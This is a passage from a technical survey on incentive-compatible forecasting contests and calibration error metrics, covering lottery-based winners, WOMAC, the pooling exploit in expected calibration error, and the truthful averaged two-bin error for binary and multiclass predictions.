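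This result depends on uncertainty about the rival. Suppose a contest has 100 events and a forecaster knows that the only rival will report the same probabilities. The forecaster can match the rival on 99 events and say 61% on one event that both consider 60% likely. The scores on the 99 matching reports cancel, so the forecaster wins if that event happens, which is 60% of the time.

Adding events therefore has opposing effects. It makes any single report less likely to decide the contest, which favors honesty. But it also lets the better forecaster pull further ahead, which gives the leader a reason to hedge and leaves the weaker forecaster with little to lose by exaggerating. Adding rivals encourages exaggeration, because each forecaster has to beat the highest score among all the others, and that score usually includes some good luck. Even skilled forecasters are then in the position of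 someone who is behind. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't learn that they are far ahead or behind.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can't be strictly truthful if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. If the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins under some outcomes and loses under others. Because there are infinitely many probabilities to report but only finitely many ways to divide the outcomes into wins and losses, some reports must win under exactly the same outcomes. An honest report among them has no better chance of winning than the others, so it can't be strictly best.

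Their solution is to let the scores determine each forecaster's chance of winning. For one event with n forecasters, the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, works like this:

1. The organizer gives each forecaster a score of 1 minus the squared error.
2. From each score, the organizer subtracts the average score of the other forecasters.
3. Each forecaster's chance of winning is 1/n plus 1/n times this difference.
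4. A random draw with these chances picks the winner.

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1, and none is negative. Since forecasters can't affect their rivals' scores, they can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which is highest when they report what they believe. If two forecasters believe 60% and report it, each wins half the time. One who reports 61% instead wins 49.995% of the time, and one who reports 100% wins 42% of the time.

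Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would be simpler, but it would give forecasters an incentive to shift their reports toward the less likely outcome, because the sum can differ from one outcome to the other.

ELF is strictly truthful regardless of a forecaster's appetite for risk, even when the forecaster thinks rivals know more. Its weakness is that with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

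With many events, the organizer can do better by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This version is strictly truthful only if the events are independent and the forecasters treat them that way, so that news about one event doesn't change their beliefs about another. The organizer can also rank all the forecasters by the number of lotteries they win. Neither version works with log loss, which has no upper limit, because the formula needs a bounded score.

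The per-event lotteries need many events to identify the best forecaster reliably. If one forecaster in a field of 100 is perfect and the rest are always completely wrong, the perfect one has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. In a short contest, one of the other 99 may well win more lotteries by luck. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, with n forecasters, a number of events proportional to n² log n is enough. Frongillo and colleagues lowered this to n log n and proved that the number can't grow more slowly than that.

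### A rule from online learning

Frongillo and colleagues found that the required number of events grows far more slowly if the organizer accepts reports that are nearly honest. They borrowed a method called multiplicative weights from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm repeatedly decides which of several experts to follow. In a contest, the organizer adds up each forecaster's scores over all events and draws a winner with chances proportional to

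e^(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number. The larger η is, the more the draw favors the leader.

One event can change a forecaster's total by at most 1, so if η is 0.0025, it can change the forecaster's odds against any rival by at most about a quarter of a percent. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost in proportion to the score, so the best report is close to the honest one. Frongillo and colleagues proved that for any η below 0.25, reporting a probability more than 4η away from the true belief is a mistake whatever the rivals do. With η at 0.0025, that limit is one percentage point.

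By their formulas, each of the following numbers of events is enough to pick, with 95% certainty, a forecaster whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| How the organizer picks the winner | Are reports honest? | Events for 100 forecasters | Events for 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Only by assumption | 1,500 | 2,400 |
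| Most lotteries won | Yes | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | Within one percentage point | 166,000 | 258,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest may need far fewer events. But the target of 0.1 is loose. In the tumor example, the doctor who says 50% for everyone has an average squared distance of 0.09 and would count as close enough to the best. Tightening the target to 0.01 multiplies every number in the table by about 100.

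Landgraf's Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Contests of that size have too few events for the guarantees of either random method to apply. The guarantees are more realistic for machine-learning competitions with very large test sets. Witkowski and colleagues and Frongillo and colleagues support their methods with proofs, not experiments.

Near-honesty also lets forecasters gain a little by studying their rivals, and some may spend time on that instead of on improving their forecasts. The organizer can reduce this gain by lowering η, but the contest then needs more events.

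### Objections to a random winner

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that they know of no important contest that has used either of these methods, and they think the random draw is a major reason. Because of the draw, the contestant with the best total score can lose, and a result that already depends on luck becomes noisier.

One reply is that the usual contest, which picks the winner by a fixed rule, also depends on luck, because chance decides the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 50% will beat one who said 5%. The random draw also matters less as the number of events grows, though the table shows how slowly that can happen.

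An organizer who can divide the prize could skip ELF's draw and pay each forecaster a share of the prize equal to their chance of winning it. Honesty would still maximize the expected payment. But with 100 forecasters, nobody could receive more than 2% of the money, and the contest would lose the single large prize that attracts people.

The strength of the objection also depends on what the organizer wants. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough events, the usual contest still tends to pick one of the best forecasters even when the reports are far from honest. If so, an organizer who only wants to find someone to hire has little reason to accept a random winner. Exaggeration does much more harm to an organizer who plans to act on the forecasts themselves.

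### Scoring against the best of the crowd

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a contest without a random draw. They argue that the trouble comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes, which are always 0 or 1 and therefore a noisy guide to the true probability. Their method, WOMAC (short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), compares each forecast with an estimate built from the other contestants' forecasts. To score one forecaster on one question, the organizer takes these steps:

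1. Set aside that forecaster and that question.
2. Use the outcomes of the other questions to find the most accurate of the remaining forecasters, for example the top 5%.
3. Average their forecasts on the question that was set aside.
4. Score the forecaster by the squared distance from this average.

The forecaster with the lowest total wins. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens after a strong forecaster gave it 6%. The ordinary squared error is 0.88, a very poor score. If the best of the other forecasters said 4% on average, the WOMAC error is only 0.0004.

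The theory behind WOMAC concerns an ideal contest in which the organizer knows the true probabilities and scores forecasts against them. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium in this contest, meaning no forecaster can gain by misreporting while the others are honest. The proof assumes, among other things, that the questions are independent and that the forecasters' errors are independent and symmetric around the truth. They also proved that a less noisy standard of comparison gives the best forecaster a better chance of winning, so the contest needs fewer questions. They don't give a formula for how many questions WOMAC needs or prove that WOMAC itself is truthful.

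Contestants might try to predict each other instead of the events. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that real outcomes determine whose forecasts enter the average, so the best guess about that average should be close to the best guess about the truth. This is plausible when the leading forecasters share most of their information, but less convincing when one forecaster knows something the others don't. If the leaders all say 30% and one contestant has good private evidence for 80%, an honest report will score badly even if the event happens. That contestant has a reason to report a number closer to 30%, even though the private evidence is what the organizer would most like to learn.

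Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of past forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, with 58 questions and 304 active users. They repeatedly drew 5 to 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them by both methods, and checked which scores better predicted people's squared error on 10 other questions.

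WOMAC scores were the better predictor in both data sets, though by a smaller margin in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the blog's contest, the result hardly changed when the researchers averaged a larger or smaller share of the top forecasters, or when they cut the field to 100 people. This suggests that WOMAC can extract more information about skill from a short contest. The experiment could not test whether WOMAC makes people more honest, because everyone in the data had forecast under other rules.

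## Calibration error for yes-or-no outcomes

Squared error depends on both miscalibration and how hard the outcomes are to predict, so a patient can't use it to judge whether to take a forecast at face value.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If this person knew the true chance of rain, the best rule would be to carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, and their average loss will be exactly the average you would calculate from the forecasts.

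Evaluators therefore want to measure how far a predictor is from calibration. The usual measures reward a doctor for giving every patient the average risk, but a small change to the formula removes that reward.

### Expected calibration error

The most popular measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator groups the cases that received the same forecast and compares that forecast with the share of the group in which the event happened. The ECE is the average gap, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

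ECE = Σ (n_v / n) × |f_v − v|.

Here n is the number of cases, v ranges over the distinct forecasts, n_v is the number of cases with forecast v, and f_v is the share of those cases in which the event happened. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a doctor forecasts a 10% risk of illness for 60 patients and a 50% risk for 40 others, and 9 of the first group and 16 of the second fall ill. The observed rates are 15% and 40%, so the gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

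The formula works poorly when a model gives almost every patient a different number, because most groups then have a single member and an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows how abruptly the ECE can change as a result. Suppose that one of two patients falls ill. A forecast of 50% for both has an ECE of zero, but forecasts of 49% for the healthy patient and 51% for the sick one have an ECE of 0.49.

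Evaluators usually respond by sorting the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. The result, the binned ECE, can vary a great deal with the number of bins. Widening the bins reduces noise but can hide finer errors that cancel within a bin. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, proved that if the bins keep getting narrower and the number of cases in each doesn't grow, even a perfectly calibrated predictor's expected error stays above a fixed positive level. They also warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not, which is a problem for a regulator who wants one standard for everybody.

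### Why pooling beats the truth

The forecaster can exploit the noise too. Suppose a doctor has two patients with independent outcomes and true risks of 20% and 80%. The doctor can report these risks or report 50% for both.

| Who falls ill | Probability | ECE of the true risks | ECE of 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the high-risk patient | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the low-risk patient | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
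| Both | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected ECE | | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Saying 50% for both halves the expected error, and it never does worse than the truth, whoever falls ill.

The cause is sampling noise. When the doctor reports the true risks, each patient forms a separate group, and a single outcome can't match a forecast of 20% or 80%. When the doctor reports 50% for both, the evaluator compares 50% with the average of the two outcomes, which is less noisy than either outcome. If exactly one patient falls ill, that average is 50% and the measured error is zero.

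With more patients, the advantage shrinks but doesn't vanish. If there are 50 patients at each risk level, the expected ECE is about 0.045 for the true risks and 0.032 for a constant 50%. If every patient has a different risk, more data doesn't help the honest forecaster. Hartline and colleagues consider true risks that range evenly from one third to two thirds. With 10,000 such patients, the expected ECE is about 0.48 for the honest forecaster and 0.004 for one who always says 50%. Dividing the scale into 30 equal bins lowers the honest forecaster's error to about 0.012, which is still three times that of the constant forecast.

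A report can score better than the truth without being calibrated. In the two-patient case, a doctor who says 60% for both patients has an expected ECE of 0.228, well below the 0.32 for reporting the true probabilities, although 60% is uninformative and wrong on average.

Hartline and colleagues proved a general version of the result in the table. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the ECE or the binned ECE, whatever the forecasts and outcomes. The replacement leaves only one group, so the error is the absolute gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. In the original groups, some forecasts may be too high and others too low. The ECE counts both kinds of gap as errors, but pooling the groups lets them cancel. The error can't rise because the absolute value of the average gap is never larger than the average of the absolute gaps.

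### Smoother measures have the same weakness

The theorem also covers two measures that don't jump when forecasts change slightly. The first is the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008. It is easier to explain using another way of computing the ECE. An evaluator chooses a weight between −1 and 1 for each forecast value, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by the weight for its forecast, and averages the results. The ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce.

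For the forecasts of 49% and 51%, the evaluator would choose a weight of −1 for one and 1 for the other. The smooth calibration error does not allow this, because two weights can differ by no more than their forecasts do, which is 0.02 in this example. The smooth error is therefore about 0.005, compared with an ECE of 0.49.

Błasiok and colleagues proposed the other measure, the distance to calibration, as the quantity that all calibration errors should approximate. It is the average distance between the forecasts and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the same example it is 0.01, because moving both forecasts to 50% makes them perfectly calibrated.

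In general, an evaluator can't compute this distance from forecasts and outcomes alone, because it also depends on which patients received which forecasts. The lower distance to calibration avoids this problem by taking the smallest value that the forecasts and outcomes allow. The smooth error always lies between half and twice the lower distance, but the true distance may be much larger than the lower one. If the lower distance is 0.01, the true distance is guaranteed only to be at most 0.4. Błasiok and colleagues proved that no measure based on forecasts and outcomes alone can avoid a square-root gap like this, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) concludes that the smooth error is essentially the best approximation available.

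Smoothness reduces the reward for pooling but doesn't remove it. For the patients with risks of 20% and 80%, the expected smooth error is 0.208 when the forecasts are the true risks and 0.16 when both forecasts are 50%. Hartline and colleagues note that the smooth error is approximately truthful in the batch setting, up to a constant factor.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a measure that needs no bins. The evaluator sorts the cases by forecast, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and divides the total's greatest distance from zero by the number of cases. The analyst has nothing to tune, but the forecaster can still gain by misreporting. For the same two patients, reporting the true risks gives an expected error of 0.24, while reporting 0% and 100% gives 0.18.

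### Making the error truthful

The repair starts with bins that the forecaster can't influence. Suppose a hospital compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each ward. Let r be a forecast, p the true probability and y the outcome, and add up the errors in one ward:

Σ(r − y) = Σ(r − p) + Σ(p − y).

The first sum on the right is the forecaster's bias, and the second is chance, which averages zero. Squaring the total and taking the expected value gives

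E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The product of bias and chance is absent because chance averages zero. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, and the variances of independent outcomes add. The report r appears only in the squared bias. Reporting the true probabilities makes that zero, so no other report can have a lower expected error.

Squaring is essential because absolute values would reward exaggeration in a ward with a single patient, just as absolute error does for a single forecast. The ECE has this flaw as well as the pooling problem. For the two patients, claiming 0% and 100% gives an expected ECE of 0.20, which is again better than the score for truthful forecasts.

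Calibration errors group patients by forecast, not by ward, so the forecaster's reports decide who shares a bin. The usual squared version of the binned ECE takes the average bias in each bin, squares it and weights it by the bin's share of all cases. For a bin with m of the n cases, this comes to

(Σ(r − y))² / (n × m).

Dividing by m brings back the pooling exploit. Chance then contributes less to the error in larger bins, so the forecaster gains by putting everyone in one bin. For two people with true risks of 20% and 80%, the expected error is 0.16 if they fall in separate bins and 0.08 if the forecaster reports 50% for both.

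Hartline and colleagues remove the bin size from the formula and divide every squared total by n² instead. The expected error is then

(1/n²) × [sum over bins of (Σ(r − p))²] + (1/n²) × Σp(1 − p).

The last sum now runs over all the cases, so grouping them differently doesn't change it. The forecaster can still choose which cases share a bin but no longer gains by doing so.

This identity also makes comparisons fair. If two forecasters predict the same cases, the difference between their expected errors is the same as if the evaluator had used the true probabilities instead of the outcomes.

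The bins may depend on the forecasts in any way, and may even be random, but they must not depend on the outcomes. An evaluator who sees the outcomes first can set the bin boundaries where the noise happens to cancel, and then the variance term is no longer the same for everyone.

### Which bins to use

Truthfulness alone doesn't make a binned error useful. If all the cases share one bin, the error measures only whether the average forecast is right. A doctor who mixes up the two patients, giving the low-risk one 80% and the high-risk one 20%, would score as well as one who reports the truth. If every case has its own bin, the formula becomes squared error with an extra division by n, and it no longer measures calibration specifically.

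The main proposal of Hartline and colleagues is the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB:

1. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1.
2. Put the cases with forecasts below the threshold in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. Add up forecast minus outcome in each bin, square the two totals, add the squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1, giving each the same weight.

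Here is how ATB and the ECE judge five possible reports for the two patients.

| Report for the 20% and 80% patients | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.228 | 0.09 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.188 |

Under ATB, no report has a better expected score than the truthful one, though reporting 50% for both patients ties with it. Pooling the patients this way still helps under some outcomes. If only the high-risk patient falls ill, the pooled report gets a perfect score of zero and the truthful report gets 0.012. But if both patients fall ill or neither does, the pooled report gets 0.25 and the truthful report gets 0.202. When the outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, the gains and losses from pooling cancel exactly.

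Two bins are enough because the metric averages over different thresholds between them. A single threshold can leave opposite errors in the same bin, where they cancel. Suppose a doctor's 10% forecasts are too low and their 30% forecasts are too high by the same total amount. A threshold at 50% would miss this, but every threshold between 10% and 30% separates the two groups and exposes both errors. Hartline and colleagues proved that averaging over thresholds detects everything the smooth error detects, because any set of gradually changing weights is a combination of simple steps from one value to another.

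ATB can also be computed without bins. A random threshold falls between two forecasts r and s with probability |r − s|, so two cases share a bin with probability 1 − |r − s|. For every ordered pair of cases, including each case paired with itself, ATB multiplies the two errors together and then by 1 − |r − s|. It then adds up the products and divides by n².

An older measure, the Laplace kernel calibration error, has nearly the same form. It replaces 1 − |r − s| with e^(−|r − s|), which also falls as forecasts move apart, and takes the square root of the result. Błasiok and colleagues recommend it because it tracks the distance to calibration and is easy to compute. However, the square root makes the measure untruthful. For the two patients, the expected error is about 0.22 for reporting the truth and 0.16 for reporting 50% on both. Without the square root, both reports get 0.08, and the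 derivation that shows ATB is truthful also applies to this version.

Evaluators who prefer ordinary bins can use the quantile-binned squared error. They sort the cases by forecast, break ties at random and cut the list into k bins of equal size. They then total the forecast minus the outcome within each bin, square the totals, add them up and multiply by k/n². Without the factor k, a forecaster who is 10 percentage points too high on every case would have a bias term of 0.01/k, which tends to zero as k grows. The designer has to set k from the number of cases alone, since a forecaster who could lower k would lower the error. Hartline and colleagues suggest the cube root of n, or 20 bins of 400 cases for a test with 8,000.

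### Why strict truthfulness needs random sampling

ATB isn't strictly truthful when the forecaster knows exactly which cases the test contains, because a constant report of 50% scores the same as the true risks. The two true risks average 50%, so reporting 50% for both leaves no overall bias for ATB to penalize.

The tie disappears if the evaluator draws the two patients at random from a population in which half have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk. Half the time, the evaluator draws one of each, and predicting 50% for both has an expected ATB of 0.08, as before. Otherwise both patients have the same risk, 50% is wrong for both, and the expected ATB is 0.17. Overall, predicting 50% has an expected ATB of 0.125, while predicting the true risks still has an expected ATB of 0.08.

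Hartline and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the forecaster must choose a rule for turning each patient's features into a forecast before the evaluator draws the sample, reporting the true probabilities is the single best rule. A constant forecast equal to the population's average risk will differ from the average risk in most samples. If the forecaster could see the sample first and report its average risk for every patient, that constant forecast would again tie with the true probabilities.

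For a calibrated predictor, the expected ATB under random sampling equals the expected squared error divided by n. In the example, the expected squared errors are 0.16 for the truth and 0.25 for the constant, so dividing by n = 2 gives 0.08 and 0.125. Lu and colleagues proved the same relation for binned squared errors in general. These measures appear to test only calibration, but among calibrated predictors they give the more informative one a better expected score.

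The preference is weak, however. With 1,000 patients from the same population, the expected ATB is 0.00016 for a doctor who reports the truth and 0.00025 for one who always says 50%. A single test is so noisy that the truthful doctor gets the lower ATB only about 54% of the time. Adding patients doesn't improve these odds, because the noise shrinks as fast as the difference does. On the same 1,000 patients, the truthful doctor would almost certainly have the lower ordinary squared error.

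A small bias can also make a well-informed doctor score worse than a constant prediction. If a doctor adds 2 percentage points to every true risk, the expected ATB for 1,000 patients is 0.00044, compared with 0.00025 for the constant. That is reasonable for a test of calibration, but it makes ATB a poor basis for choosing which doctor to consult. Lu and colleagues similarly limit their ranking guarantees to predictors that are nearly calibrated. They warn that language models can fail to meet this condition because the later stages of training often leave their stated probabilities poorly calibrated.

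A designer can break the tie on a known set of cases by adding a little squared error. Gokul and colleagues add such a term to their measures for sequential forecasts, with a weight that shrinks as the sample grows. With a weight of 0.1, the two-patient scores become 0.096 for the truth and 0.105 for a constant 50%. The sum is strictly truthful because squared error is. If the weight on squared error tends to zero, the sum still tends to zero for calibrated forecasters.

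### How well ATB measures calibration

ATB is complete and sound, the two properties that separate a calibration error from other truthful scores. It is complete because the expected error of calibrated forecasts is at most 1/(4n), which tends to zero as the sample grows. It is sound because it lies between (2/9)s² and 6s, where s is the smooth error, so it can't tend to zero while s stays large. The quantile-binned squared error is also complete and sound if the number of bins and the number of cases in each both keep growing.

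The square in the lower bound makes ATB hard to interpret on the scale of probabilities. A version that uses absolute values instead of squares stays within constant factors of the smooth error, but the pooling exploit works on it. In the two-patient example, it gives 0.256 for reporting the true probabilities and 0.16 for reporting 50% for both patients.

ATB changes only gradually with the forecasts. Moving every forecast by one percentage point changes ATB by at most 0.06, and in practice often by much less. In the example where the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, ATB rises from 0 to 0.0024.

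ATB is also fast to compute. After sorting the n forecasts, a computer needs one pass through the list, because the bins change only when the threshold crosses a forecast. The total time grows in proportion to n log n. The fastest known methods take time proportional to n log² n for the smooth error and n² log n for the lower distance to calibration. With a million forecasts, computing the lower distance exactly is impractical, while ATB takes little longer than the sort.

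An evaluator can use ATB to test whether a predictor is calibrated. A calibrated predictor's ATB on n cases is at most 1/n with probability at least 75%, so a value well above 0.001 on 1,000 cases is a warning sign. Detecting a predictor whose lower distance to calibration is d takes a number of cases proportional to 1/d². Hartline and colleagues proved that using a different calibration error can't reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

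### When outcomes depend on each other

The proof of truthfulness assumes that outcomes are independent, because otherwise their variances don't add. Suppose two candidates compete for one seat and have chances of 20% and 80%. Exactly one will win, so if a forecaster pools them by saying 50% for both, the two errors always cancel and the ATB is zero. Reporting the true probabilities gives a worse expected ATB of 0.048.

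When outcomes are correlated, a forecaster can benefit from the opposite distortion. Suppose two neighboring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and it rains either in both or in neither. Honest forecasts of 50% share a bin, their errors always have the same sign, and ATB is 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for one town and 80% for the other lowers ATB to 0.202, because many thresholds now put the towns in separate bins. The same incentive could arise in medicine when patients catch an infection from one another. The designer can reduce it by choosing test cases that don't influence each other, such as one patient per household.

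Independence also makes a truthful calibration error possible. Hartline and colleagues explain why one might expect none to exist. In the classical theory of truthful scores, moving a report in a straight line toward the outcome must lower the error, but calibration error can rise along the way. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. A forecaster who always says 50% looks calibrated, and so does one who predicts every outcome perfectly. But a forecaster halfway between them, who says 25% before each 0 and 75% before each 1, is clearly miscalibrated.

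The classical theory lets a forecaster report any joint distribution, including those with dependent outcomes. A mixture of two distributions with independent outcomes usually has dependent outcomes, so the straight line between two such distributions leaves the set of reports that a calibration error has to handle. The guarantee also requires the forecaster to make all forecasts before seeing any outcome, since a forecaster who has seen early results can use later forecasts to offset bad luck.

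### When the developer wants something else

A developer may do better by misreporting if its reward depends on anything other than the expected error. Suppose a regulator approves forecasters whose ATB is at most 0.1. In the two-patient case, the truthful doctor passes only if the high-risk patient alone falls ill, which has a 64% chance. A doctor who says 50% for both passes whenever exactly one patient falls ill, which has a 68% chance. If the regulator raises the limit to 0.21, the truthful doctor always passes and the other still passes 68% of the time. A prize for the lowest ATB, like one for the lowest squared error, would also reward developers for raising their chance of winning rather than lowering their expected error.

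Developers may also profit from the forecasts themselves. Suppose a company sells an operation and raises one patient's forecast from 5% to 55%. If the test has 1,000 patients and the other forecasts are true, this adds only 0.00000025 to the expected ATB. The average squared error would rise by 0.00025, a thousand times as much. ATB rises so little because it squares the total bias across many patients, which a single false forecast hardly changes. Even a small profit from the operation could therefore make the false forecast worthwhile for the company.

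ATB also gives the doctor little reason to learn more about the patients. A doctor who knows only the average risk of the patients in the test already gets the best expected error. Under random sampling, learning each patient's risk improves the expected ATB in the running example by 0.09/n, or 0.00009 for 1,000 patients. If tests or records cost the doctor anything, a reward based on ATB alone would have to be very large to cover them.

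The variance term depends on the set of cases, not on the report. As with the Brier score, developers who choose their own test cases can get a better result by picking easy ones. They can also lower the expected ATB by adding patients, so the designer has to fix both the cases and their number.

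## Calibration error with many classes

Many models choose among more than two classes. The camera system in a self-driving car, for example, might give each image a probability of showing no creature, a person or an animal. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) compares two predictions for the same image. Both give 90% to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 10% to a person and the other to an animal. A car might need to act differently in the two cases, yet the usual calibration tests treat the predictions as identical because they use only the probability of the most likely class.

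### Three kinds of calibration

Suppose a model gives an image a 30% chance of showing a person, 10% an animal and 60% neither. The kind of calibration the model has determines what a user can conclude from these numbers.

| Kind of calibration | Images the evaluator groups together | What must hold in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All that received exactly 60%, 30% and 10% | 60% show no creature, 30% a person and 10% an animal |
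| Classwise | All that received 30% for a person, whatever the other two numbers (and likewise for every other class and probability) | 30% show a person |
| Confidence | All whose highest probability was 60%, whichever class it belonged to | The top class is right for 60% |

Full and classwise calibration are equivalent with two classes, but with three, a model can be classwise and confidence calibrated without being fully calibrated. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three classes, using each of the six possible orderings equally often. When it predicts 60%, 30% and 10%, the true frequencies are 50%, 40% and 10%. When it predicts 60%, 10% and 30%, they are 70%, 0% and 30%. Across these two groups, the first class occurs 60% of the time, as predicted, and the other errors cancel in the same way. The model is still not fully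 calibrated, because in the second group it gives a 10% chance to a class that never occurs.

Confidence calibration alone guarantees even less. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) shows that a confidence-calibrated model's confidence can be far from its accuracy for every class it predicts. For example, a model might always be 60% confident and choose "person" and "animal" equally often. If it is right 90% of the time when it chooses "person" and 30% of the time when it chooses "animal", it is right 60% of the time overall and so counts as confidence-calibrated.

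Full calibration is the most useful kind but the hardest to test. With many classes, hardly any two images receive the same list of probabilities, so an evaluator rarely has enough data to compare predictions with frequencies. Most evaluators therefore test classwise or confidence calibration instead.

### Truthful errors for averages

*Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the multi-class paper cited above, extended the truthful squared error to many classes. The method works for any quantity that is an average over outcomes. Suppose treatment costs nothing for a benign tumor, $10,000 for a borderline one and $40,000 for a malignant one. A doctor who gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% expects an average cost of $7,000, and an evaluator can test that figure as if it were a probability.

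Let φ(y) be the number attached to outcome y, μ its true average for a given case, and r the average that the forecaster reports. The evaluator sorts the n cases into bins and calculates

error = (1/n²) × [sum over bins of (Σ(r − φ(y)))²].

By the same variance argument as for yes-or-no outcomes, the expected error is

(1/n²) × [sum over bins of (Σ(r − μ))²] + (1/n²) × Σ Var(φ(y)).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero for the true averages, so the error is truthful.

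For the classwise version, φ(y) is 1 if a given class occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that class. The evaluator calculates the error for each class and averages the results. The true probabilities minimize each expected error, so they also minimize the average. For the full version, φ(y) is a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The evaluator bins the cases by their whole prediction and adds up the squares for all entries in the list.

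### Why the bins must not depend on outcomes

As with yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator must fix the bins without looking at the outcomes, but some popular methods use the outcomes to choose them. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) introduced ECE-sweep, which keeps increasing the number of bins as long as the observed accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. *TCE* (2023) uses a different method to fit its bins to the outcomes. These methods are meant to estimate calibration error more accurately, but they would undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities that a truthful formula provides.

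Suppose, for example, that the evaluator applies the truthful squared error to the two patients with true risks of 20% and 80%. The evaluator gives each patient a separate bin but merges the bins if only the patient with the lower forecast falls ill. A doctor who reports the true risks then has an expected error of 0.067. A doctor who reports 80% for the low-risk patient and 20% for the high-risk one has an expected error of only 0.055.

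Swapping the forecasts improves the expected score because the evaluator merges the bins when the swap does worst. There is a 64% chance that only the high-risk patient falls ill. Both swapped forecasts are then far off, but their errors cancel exactly in the merged bin. With two fixed bins, the expected error would be 0.08 for the truthful forecasts and 0.26 for the swapped ones.

### Choosing an easier class to check

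Confidence calibration needs a different treatment because the forecaster's reported probabilities determine which outcome counts as a success. For each case, the evaluator checks whether the class with the highest reported probability occurs, so the forecaster can switch to a class that is easier to score well on.

Lu and colleagues give a counterexample that works with three or more classes. Suppose there are three classes, and in every case A has a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the evaluator compares 1/2 with how often A occurs. There is no bias, and the variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 per case, so the expected squared error over n cases is 0.25/n.

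The forecaster can instead report 1/3 for every class. If the evaluator's rule for ties selects B, which occurs a third of the time, there is again no bias, but chance now contributes only 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. The expected error falls to 0.222/n, although the report no longer shows which class is most likely. The trick can also work without a tie. If the true probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, a forecaster who reports 30%, 40% and 30% makes B the top class at its correct probability and lowers the error from 0.25/n to 0.24/n.

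The reward can be much larger with more classes. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and a model can always name one with a 95% chance of being right. Its honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.0475/n. If it instead gives every class 1%, its expected error is 0.0099/n, about a fifth as much.

A later version of the paper removes this reward by adding the share of wrong top answers, divided by n, to the error. In the example with three classes, the results are:

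| Report for A, B and C | Class checked | Original error × n | Added term × n | Corrected error × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | A | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | B | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.889 |

If the checked class has true probability q and the forecaster reports q for it, chance contributes q(1 − q) to the error and the added term contributes 1 − q. The total is 1 − q², which falls as q rises, so the forecaster does best by ranking the most likely class first. Reporting any probability other than q for that class adds bias, which the squared error penalizes as before.

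The added term is at most 1/n, or 0.0002 on a test of 5,000 images. By comparison, a model whose confidence is always 10 percentage points too high would get an error of about 0.002 from that overconfidence alone with five equal bins. Because the added term approaches zero as the test grows, the corrected error is still complete and sound for confidence calibration, provided the bins are suitable.

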